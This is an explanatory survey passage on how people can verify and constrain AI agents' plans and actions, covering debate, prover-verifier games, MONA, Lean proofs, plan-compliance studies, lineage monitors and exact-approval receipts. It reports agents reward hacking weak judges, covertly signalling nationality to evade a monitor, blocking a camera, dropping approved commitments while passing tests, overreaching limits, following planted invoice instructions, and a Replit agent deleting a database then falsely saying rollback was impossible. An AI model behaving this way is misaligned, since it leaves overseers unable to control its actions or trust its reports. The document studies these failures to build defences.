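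3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training examples, and the next round begins.

Ideally, the verifier would end up accepting all the helpful solutions and rejecting every incorrect one. Write c(x, z) = 1 if solution z to problem x is correct and 0 if not, and v(x, z) = 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 if not. For the helpful prover h, *completeness* requires

c(x, h(x)) = v(x, h(x)) = 1 for every problem x.

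*Soundness* requires that for every prover s of the same kind, however sneaky,

if c(x, s(x)) = 0, then v(x, s(x)) = 0.

Real models only approximate this. Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find convincing errors, while the helpful prover solved more problems. People checked the helpful solutions faster and more accurately as training went on, even though only the small verifier had checked solutions during training. By the end, the solutions were as easy to check as those of the model before training, and far more of them were correct. But the model still solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*.

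The gap between the two models has to be neither too large nor too small. Training worked well when the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's computing power but became unstable at a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool. This is a reason for caution about applying the result to people, because nobody can set the gap in ability between them and a future agent.

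For an agent's plan, the need for known answers is the bigger obstacle. School maths problems come with answers, but a developer would need many complex plans reliably labelled as authorised or not, and reviewers can't supply those labels. Kirchner and colleagues also point out that a legible solution can be checked regardless of how the model arrived at it. This is a strength in maths, but an easily checked written plan might still differ from what the agent is going to do.

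Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, try to avoid the legibility tax by using two models. They train the first only to find correct solutions, then train the second, the "translator", to put those solutions into a form that is easy to check. With an agent, someone would also have to confirm that the translated plan leads to the same actions as the original.

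### Two models argue before a judge

*Debate* gives the reviewer a second AI system to look for flaws in the first one's plan. The hope is that a person can confirm a flaw she would never have found herself. If the second system reports that change 2,817 lets visitors on the guest network reach the payroll server, the engineer can check that one change instead of all 4,000.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) tested debate with people who knew little about the subject. Its experiments had 507 participants in total and covered ten scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life. In the basic version, a participant chose which of two statements was true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy defended one statement in three turns of at most 100 words.

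Debate raised the share of correct choices from 41.3 to 57.6 percent (p = 0.028). In a comparison condition, participants could question a single model that argued for one answer, right or wrong. Their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So adding a second model to argue the other side seems to help. However, guessing would give 50 percent, and people who had read a debate still chose wrongly more than 40 percent of the time. Combining several judges' choices by weighted voting did better, with 65.3 percent correct.

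AI judges benefited less reliably. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though this drop may be due to chance (p = 0.068).

Some of this inconsistency may come from how judges treat criticism. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, another said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged the solution. Debate helped in three of five combinations of models, mainly because the judge approved fewer wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising errors, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without testing it. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule,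 but it is sensible for a reviewer to check an objection before relying on it.

Elasky and colleagues also found that further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. If that holds for plans, a reviewer could get most of the benefit from one independent critique, which she is much more likely to read than a long argument.

Debate can also be part of training, where it might prevent a model from learning to exploit its judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on maths problems with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge read only the solutions, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and accuracy fell as training continued. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes that went to the solution,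 and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

The judge stayed reliable for much longer with a critic. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent when trained on the known correct answers. The two-point gain matters less than accuracy staying high afterward, because a developer without known answers can't tell when to stop training.

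The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge was biased toward long texts. Limiting objections to 150 words solved this, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limit can keep a critic from explaining a subtle flaw. It therefore suits the most complex plans poorly, because those are where a reviewer most needs the explanation.

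Two models may predict the effects of a change far better than the engineer can, but she is a better judge of what she meant to authorize. If a critic points out that the plan opens her colleagues' mailboxes to a scanner, she still has to decide whether she would have agreed to that.

### Rewarding only steps that an overseer can foresee

Prover-verifier games and debate try to bring a difficult plan within the reviewer's reach. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, instead try to keep training from producing plans that are out of reach. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a in situation s that maximises

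r(s, a) + expected later rewards.

An early step can therefore pay off through results that come much later, even if no person understands the connection. MONA removes the later rewards and favours the action that maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing how things turn out.

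One test of MONA uses a simple grid world in which an agent should push one box into a hole. The run ends when a camera detects a box going into the hole. The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 per step. It can cheat by pushing a box in front of the camera and then getting both boxes into the hole. If this takes 20 extra steps, the agent loses 0.20 but gains 1 for the second box, so ordinary training teaches it to cheat. Under MONA, the agent loses 0.01 for a step toward blocking the camera and gets no approval from an overseer who sees no use in that step, so it has no incentive to learn the trick.

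In a test with language models, the agent had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. After ordinary training, the agent conveyed nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described the same finances more sceptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality found almost none. The agent trained with MONA didn't do this, and its decisions were about as accurate as possible without knowing the nationality.

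The protection depends on keeping outcomes out of the approval. In one variant, approval for a summary depended on how well a fixed copy of the model then decided on the loan. The agent soon learned to signal nationality to that copy. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduced the camera result, says the method may come closer to ordinary training the more approval depends on outcomes.

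MONA also doesn't prevent a single step from fooling the overseer, and an agent might still follow a long deceptive plan for reasons that this training didn't create. It limits the agent's ability too. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA. In Go this would be a pure loss, since the rules define winning exactly. When the goal is vaguer, a baffling move with a high score may be brilliant or may have exploited a mistake in the scoring, and the overseer can't tell which. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes people could still mostly detect.

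An engineer would probably find the plans of an agent trained this way easier to follow. But the overseer who approved the agent's steps during training worked for the developer and had never heard of the engineer's company, so that approval is little evidence of what the engineer has authorised.

### Seventeen million lines that nobody had to read

In November 2026, mathematicians accepted an argument far too long for any of them to read. Levent Alpöge had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude, as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which software can check every step of a proof. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers confirmed four things within a day:

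- The formal statement of the hypothesis says what mathematicians mean by it.
- The code compiles without errors.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement.
- Several independent checking programs accept the proof.

Only the first of these needed a mathematician's judgement, and the text to be judged was very short. It says that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. This statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports, and experts had vetted it. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file, and two programs confirmed that it matched the theorem Alpöge had proved.

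The checkers didn't need to trust Claude or understand its strategy. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran further checks, also without errors, and began a guide to the proof for human readers. The 22 November version was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that the guide itself didn't prove, so people knew the theorem was true before they had a full explanation of why.

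An agent's plan can be just as long and its strategy just as obscure, so it is natural to want the same arrangement. The theorem to prove would be something like

for every action a in the plan, Authorised(a).

Software can list the actions and check a proof about them, but most delegated tasks have no exact definition of "Authorised". The same instruction from a manager can authorise a $150 courier just before a deadline but not a week earlier. The principal can't define the term by listing every permitted action either, because she hired the agent partly to think of actions that she wouldn't. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) argues more generally that many tasks have subjective or fuzzy descriptions, so people have to verify the results.

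Somebody can write a definition, but the proof then applies only to that definition. The Riemann hypothesis needed just one statement, which experts have had plenty of time to examine in advance of any proof. Every delegated task needs a new definition, often within minutes, and it can easily be wrong, as FormalJudge's condition for the hotel booking was. An agent that writes the definition itself could make it too easy to satisfy. Farquhar and colleagues trained another agent that had to write tests for a program and then the program, and it learned to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass.

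The volunteers could also check an inert copy of the proof, where any malicious code in the original files could not affect them. A plan has to act on the world, so a proof about a plan is only as reliable as the facts it assumes and its description of each action.

Some tasks come much closer to mathematics, usually because their limits concern things that software can observe completely:

| Task | Limit that software can check | What still needs judgement |
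|---|---|---|
| Make a calculation faster | The new program gives the same output for every permitted input | Whether the old output was right |
| Remove duplicate files | At the end, an identical copy of every deleted file remains | Whether somebody needed a file in both places |
| Pay invoices | Each is under 500 euros and goes to an account on a fixed list | Whether the goods arrived |
| Analyse records on a sealed computer | Nothing leaves the machine except one report | Whether the report reveals something private |

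In these tasks, the plan can be as clever as the agent can make it. The engineer could use the same approach for part of her problem by requiring a proof that, once all 4,000 changes are in place, no device on the guest network can reach the payroll server. If the model of the network is accurate, she can rely on the proof without understanding change 2,817. She would still have to think of the other connections that matter, and an agent that knows the network better than she does may know of one she has left out.

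## Whether the actions taken stay within the approved plan

Suppose the engineer gets her proof that the 4,000 changes would keep the guest network away from the payroll server, and she approves them. The agent still has to make the changes. It might skip some, improvise when a device doesn't respond, or carry on after a colleague has altered the network. In most agent products, an approved plan is just more text for the model to read, and the software doesn't compare each action with it. (CaMeL is an exception, because its interpreter runs the same program that the reviewer saw.)

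### Approved requests that agents dropped

Felder and colleagues examined the code that agents produced from the 32 plans developers had accepted in their Waypoint study. Half of the plans used Waypoint's structure and half were ordinary plans. Agents carried out all of them without human intervention. The researchers picked out 51 requests that developers had made during review and that the accepted plans included, such as requests for a behaviour, a way of building it or a test. They checked each request against the changed files, the agent's recorded actions and the test results.

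The agents kept 42 of these 51 commitments (31 of 33 in the Waypoint plans and 11 of 18 in the ordinary ones). One developer hadn't wanted the agent to change 83 places in the code individually, so the accepted plan introduced a shared module that all of them would use. The agent created the module but connected only one place to it and edited the rest individually. Another developer had asked the agent to finish by checking its work against every requirement in the original request. The plan included this check, but the agent never did it.

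All 32 implementations passed every test of the requested features. So did 16 further runs in which the agent had no plan, which means passing is not evidence that an agent followed its plan. The tests covered the database and the programming interface but not what appears on the screen, so one agent passed them all even though it stopped after the server side and left out the web and mobile changes it had planned.

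The gap between 31 of 33 and 11 of 18 may not come from the way the plans were written, because Waypoint also instructs the agent to run the plan's checks and attach evidence to each one. Agents dropped seven commitments from ordinary plans, and six of these concerned tests, final checks or delivering the work in stages, where such instructions should help most. The commitments also came from only 13 developers, and the two sets were of different kinds. The study is therefore weak evidence for one plan format over another, but good evidence that an agent can drop something a reviewer asked for and still appear to have finished.

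### How closely coding agents follow a plan

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined many more runs in which agents built on four models tried to fix real software bugs. Felder and colleagues cite a count of 16,991 runs, and a later count gives 21,120. The software did not enforce the standard plan in the agents' instructions, which had four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch.

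Liu and colleagues score a run on three measures:

- *phase compliance* (PPC), the share of planned phases that appear at all
- *order compliance* (POC), the share of planned phases that first appear in the right relative order
- *fidelity* (PPF), the number of planned phases divided by that number plus any other kinds of phase the agent added

The overall score is their geometric mean:

PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3).

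An agent that finds the code and patches it but writes no test before or after carries out two of the four phases, in the right order. Its score is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63, even though it left out half the plan. On the main set of 500 bugs, average scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.92, depending on the model and on whether the agent fixed the bug. On a harder set, compliance was 13 percent lower on average.

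Some departures seem to come from habits the models learned in training. Even without a plan, the agents followed much of the standard workflow. When told to write the test after the patch, Devstral-small often still wrote it first. GPT-5 mini tended to skip the test on easy bugs and kept closer to the plan on hard ones. Liu and colleagues also suspect that a plan loses influence as the context fills up with file contents and error messages. Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models, which fits this explanation.

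Departing from the plan sometimes helped. Without a plan, each model fixed between 11 and 34 bugs that it had failed to fix with one, although much of this was chance. When the researchers counted only bugs with consistent results, the range was 4 to 16. In the cases they inspected, the standard plan had led agents to write a faulty test and then keep trying to satisfy it. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) reports behavioural drift in about 86 percent of runs on one set of bugs and 78 percent on another, although some behaviour outside the plan looked productive. A monitor that stopped the agent at every departure would interrupt many runs, and some of those interruptions would prevent an improvement.

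These agents were departing from a general workflow that no reviewer had approved for the particular job. A reviewer has less reason to care about the order of steps than about whether the agent leaves out something she asked for or crosses a limit she set.

### Limits can lapse while the work continues

An agent is more likely to cross a limit during a long run. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and an agent that has forgotten a limit can still appear to be doing its task correctly.

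In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents exceed their limits in simulated work ranging from sorting mail to releasing software. Every task was legitimate, nobody attacked the agent, and there was always an allowed way to finish. The researchers varied whether the agent was under pressure, whether a summary of its earlier work left out the limits, and whether a forbidden action was technically possible. In the main experiment, agents overreached in 55 percent of runs when the limits were missing and the action was possible. They rarely did so when only one of these conditions held, and restoring the original limits brought the rate to zero. In a separate comparison, agents overreached in 87 percent of runs when the summary omitted the limits and in none when it kept them.

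An agent can hardly follow a limit that is no longer in its context, so the 87 percent mostly reflects how attractive the forbidden actions were. The zero is more encouraging, but it may not hold elsewhere, since agents in the laboratory copy of Yue's inbox sometimes deleted mail even after the researchers repeated the rule.

A model can also follow a rule less often as a conversation goes on, even while the rule is still in its context. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested models on a long debugging job with eight formatting rules. Three required something, such as an incident number in every response, and five banned something, such as bullet points. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73 percent of trials at turn 5 and 33 percent at turn 16, but it included the incident number every time. Two of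 the three other models with detailed results showed the same pattern. The third, Gemma 4 31B, almost never broke a rule. Repeating the rules early enough restored compliance.

Formatting rules are only a stand-in for prohibitions, and Gamage has not tested whether "don't delete anything" fades at the same rate. If it does, an agent that still sends the hourly report a reviewer asked for could easily mislead her. The report would show that the agent retains an instruction to do something, but not whether it retains the prohibitions.

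### Allowed steps that add up to a forbidden result

An agent can also break a limit through a series of steps that each look fine. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and report to an outside auditor, who may receive "summary totals only". Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send it to the auditor. A reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it, because the tool is allowed, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable.

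To catch such cases, their monitor keeps a record of where each file came from, its *lineage*. Write L(z) for the sources of file z. When the agent creates a new file z′ from inputs z₁ to zₖ, the rule is

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ).

The new file inherits all the sources of its inputs. If the agent had first copied the raw rows into a draft and then built report.csv from the draft, the lineage of report.csv would still include the raw rows.

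The rule is deliberately cautious, so lineage alone can't settle the question. A file containing nothing but totals also has the raw rows in its lineage, because the totals are sums of those rows. The monitor therefore has to consider how the agent derived the file, for example by copying or by adding up, and compare that with the user's restriction. Before a consequential action, it returns one of three verdicts:

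- *unknown*, if the record of the relevant lineage is incomplete
- *violation*, if the record is complete and the action's effect would break the user's restriction
- *allowed*, otherwise

Because the monitor tests for completeness first, it doesn't treat missing evidence as a sign of safety.

Hossain and colleagues then tested what reviewers need to see. They assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of the approval screen, 20 to each. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions.

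| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action and its arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original restriction and a log of all events in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with related events linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

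In the invoice case, the last version included the statement "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows" but didn't label this a violation, so reviewers still had to compare it with the restriction.

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The further benefit of organising those facts is uncertain, with an adjusted estimate of a 7.9 percentage point reduction and a 95 percent interval from a 19.7 point reduction to a 3.8 point increase. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the organised version, so a single sentence may be too short to explain a long chain.

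Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Real reviewers may well do worse, because unsafe requests are much rarer at work than in this study, and Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands that appeared among ordinary ones. The volunteers also saw only accurate statements, so the study doesn't show whether they would have noticed an inaccurate one.

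In a separate test without people, the monitor recognised 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. When the researchers let it block violations and unknowns automatically, the number of runs with an unauthorised effect fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another, but each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. When some records were missing, the monitor recognised only 51 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, compared with 69 when it had all the records.

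OpenAI also concluded that checking single actions isn't enough. During internal use of its long-running model, it saw sequences of actions in which every step could look acceptable but nobody would have approved the outcome. Before restoring access, the company added a monitor that checks the whole sequence as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a user's limit. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue.

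To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It published no detection rates, and a replay of known failures can't show how the monitor would handle new ones. By July 2026, the model had been back in limited use for several weeks, and OpenAI had noticed no serious circumvention in that time.

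### Tying approval to one exact action

A well-informed approval can still end up covering the wrong thing if the agent changes the recipient afterwards or acts twice. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, teaches that people should approve one exact effect in one exact state, and never a goal. For a program that publishes a make-up quiz, the procedure goes roughly like this:

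1. The program prepares the request without carrying it out. The request contains the quiz, the students, the opening and closing times, and conditions that must hold, such as that nobody has attempted the quiz yet.
2. It computes a *digest* of the request, a short code that changes if anything in the request changes.
3. A person approves the request. The program stores the approval with the digest, the person's identity, an expiry time 15 minutes away and a number that works only once.
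4. Immediately before publishing, the program computes the digest again, confirms that the approval is unexpired and unused, and rechecks the conditions.
5. If anything has changed, it stops and prepares a new request.

Other systems use a similar idea. *Agenra* (2026) issues a single-use permit for one operation with its exact arguments. *LEANGUARD* (2026) requires the confirmation to come from trusted software outside the model, so an agent can't pass the check by claiming that the customer has already agreed.

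Checking that an agent's request matches the approved wording isn't enough, because circumstances can change after the approval. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with approval to change the status of invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". If the company blocks the vendor before the agent acts, the approval should lapse even though the request is the same. The paper's system, EffectMatch, ties each approval to a particular version of the data, so blocking the vendor cancels the approval.

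EffectMatch also checks what the action did. A database might automatically add a notification whenever someone marks an invoice as paid, which nobody approved. Let A be the set of approved changes and E the set of changes that occurred. There are three possible results:

- *exact*, if EffectMatch has established all the changes and E = A
- *diverged*, if it has established all the changes and E ≠ A
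- *indeterminate*, if it can't establish that it has found them all

Where the database allows it, EffectMatch makes the change provisionally, compares E with A, and undoes everything unless they match. In the example, E contains an extra notification, so the invoice stays pending. Because EffectMatch observes the database, it can find effects that a tool's description leaves out, which Soteria can miss.

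Zhang and colleagues tested this on 12 shopping, customer-support and travel tasks whose approved results they had written out beforehand. EffectMatch accepted all 36 correct runs and rejected all 117 runs with a wrong result. A simpler safeguard, which undid the work only when a tool reported an error, let through every altered value and every extra change.

An email or a bank transfer usually can't be provisional. In those cases EffectMatch can only limit the request beforehand, compare the outcome afterwards and delay later steps that depend on it. Somebody also has to specify the approved result in full. The researchers wrote the specifications for the 12 tasks by hand, and in a larger test of 206 tasks they used the saved results of correct runs. A principal who delegates a new task doesn't have a correct result to copy from.

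### Records the agent doesn't write

After something goes wrong, the user may see the agent's own account first. The UT Austin slides describe a case from July 2025 in which an agent on Replit, a coding platform, erased a live database despite repeated instructions to freeze the code. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent admitted the deletion but told the user that a rollback was impossible, when in fact the data could be restored. A user who believed the agent might have given up on recovering the records.

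The slides recommend recording a *receipt* for every effect, showing who approved it, which conditions the program rechecked and which objects changed, and then comparing the receipt with the real system. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) similarly counts an agent's work as verifiable only if evidence outside the model's own account can establish whether it succeeded, whether it complied with policy and what important side effects it had. The paper reviews research up to August 2026 and finds that the evidence that agents can now act in more places is much stronger than the evidence that anyone can verify the results.

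The agent should supply neither the approved result nor the actual result, so that the comparison between them is independent. Zhang and colleagues point out that if the agent derives the approved result from its own request, or reports the actual result itself, it is in effect vouching for itself. For example, an agent that misunderstood "find open reservations" could describe a booking as the approved result, make the booking and report a match.

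Waypoint's records are only partly independent in this sense. Its 16 plans contained 210 completion criteria. The agents marked 161 as complete and attached evidence, such as a command and its output. The other 49 needed a person's judgement and stayed open. A reviewer can rerun the commands, which is far better than reading "done", but she still has to judge whether each command tests what she asked for. Felder and colleagues argue that records should keep the agent's account separate from any independent check and link each result to the commitment it fulfils. A developer who asked for a 30-day trash folder could then go straight from that request to the code and its test.

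### How much a plan should fix in advance

These remedies work best on precise plans, which people find hardest to use. "Clear out the old newsletters" is easy to read, but it leaves the agent to decide which messages are newsletters and which are old. A list of 3,000 message numbers specifies exactly what to delete, but Yue could hardly read it carefully, and it would be incomplete as soon as the next newsletter arrived.

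Longer plans also go out of date more easily. Suppose a plan has 40 steps, and each has a 3 percent chance of needing different details by the time the agent reaches it. If the steps are independent, the plan can run as approved only about 30 percent of the time (0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 0.30). In the other 70 percent, a strict system has to stop for new approval at least once, and reviewers who see many such requests are likely to read them less carefully. A looser system lets the agent adapt, but then the approval may no longer cover what the agent does.

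One practitioner whom Felder and colleagues interviewed said that requirements could change during the work, and another said that exploratory work was partly uncertain from the start. The researchers draw on older studies of human work that treat a plan as something people interpret as they go, rather than a script. The agents that fixed bugs only without the standard plan also show that principals don't always want exact obedience.

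A reviewer can ease the dilemma by being strict about some things and leaving others open. The UT Austin slides sort actions by their consequences. An agent may read files or edit its own working copy without asking, but it needs exact approval to send an email or publish a grade, and deleting data requires two people or an emergency procedure. If nobody is available to approve, the agent has to wait. In the engineer's case, the reviewer could let the agent update the devices in any order but require it to keep the guest network separate from the payroll server.

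She also has to decide what would require a new approval. Software can easily detect a new recipient, a higher price or a device that wasn't on the list, but it is harder to tell whether the task has changed in substance. If the agent discovers that the guest network shares equipment with the office printers, moving the printers could be part of the job or a new one.

Felder and colleagues want agents to seek approval again when a plan's scope, assumptions or evidence change. The list of assumptions in a Waypoint plan could help, since each entry is a reason the reviewer accepted the plan. If the engineer's plan includes the assumption that only guests use this equipment, the agent should stop when it finds the printers there and wait for her to decide what to do. But if the agent never wrote the assumption down, nothing in the plan will require it to stop.
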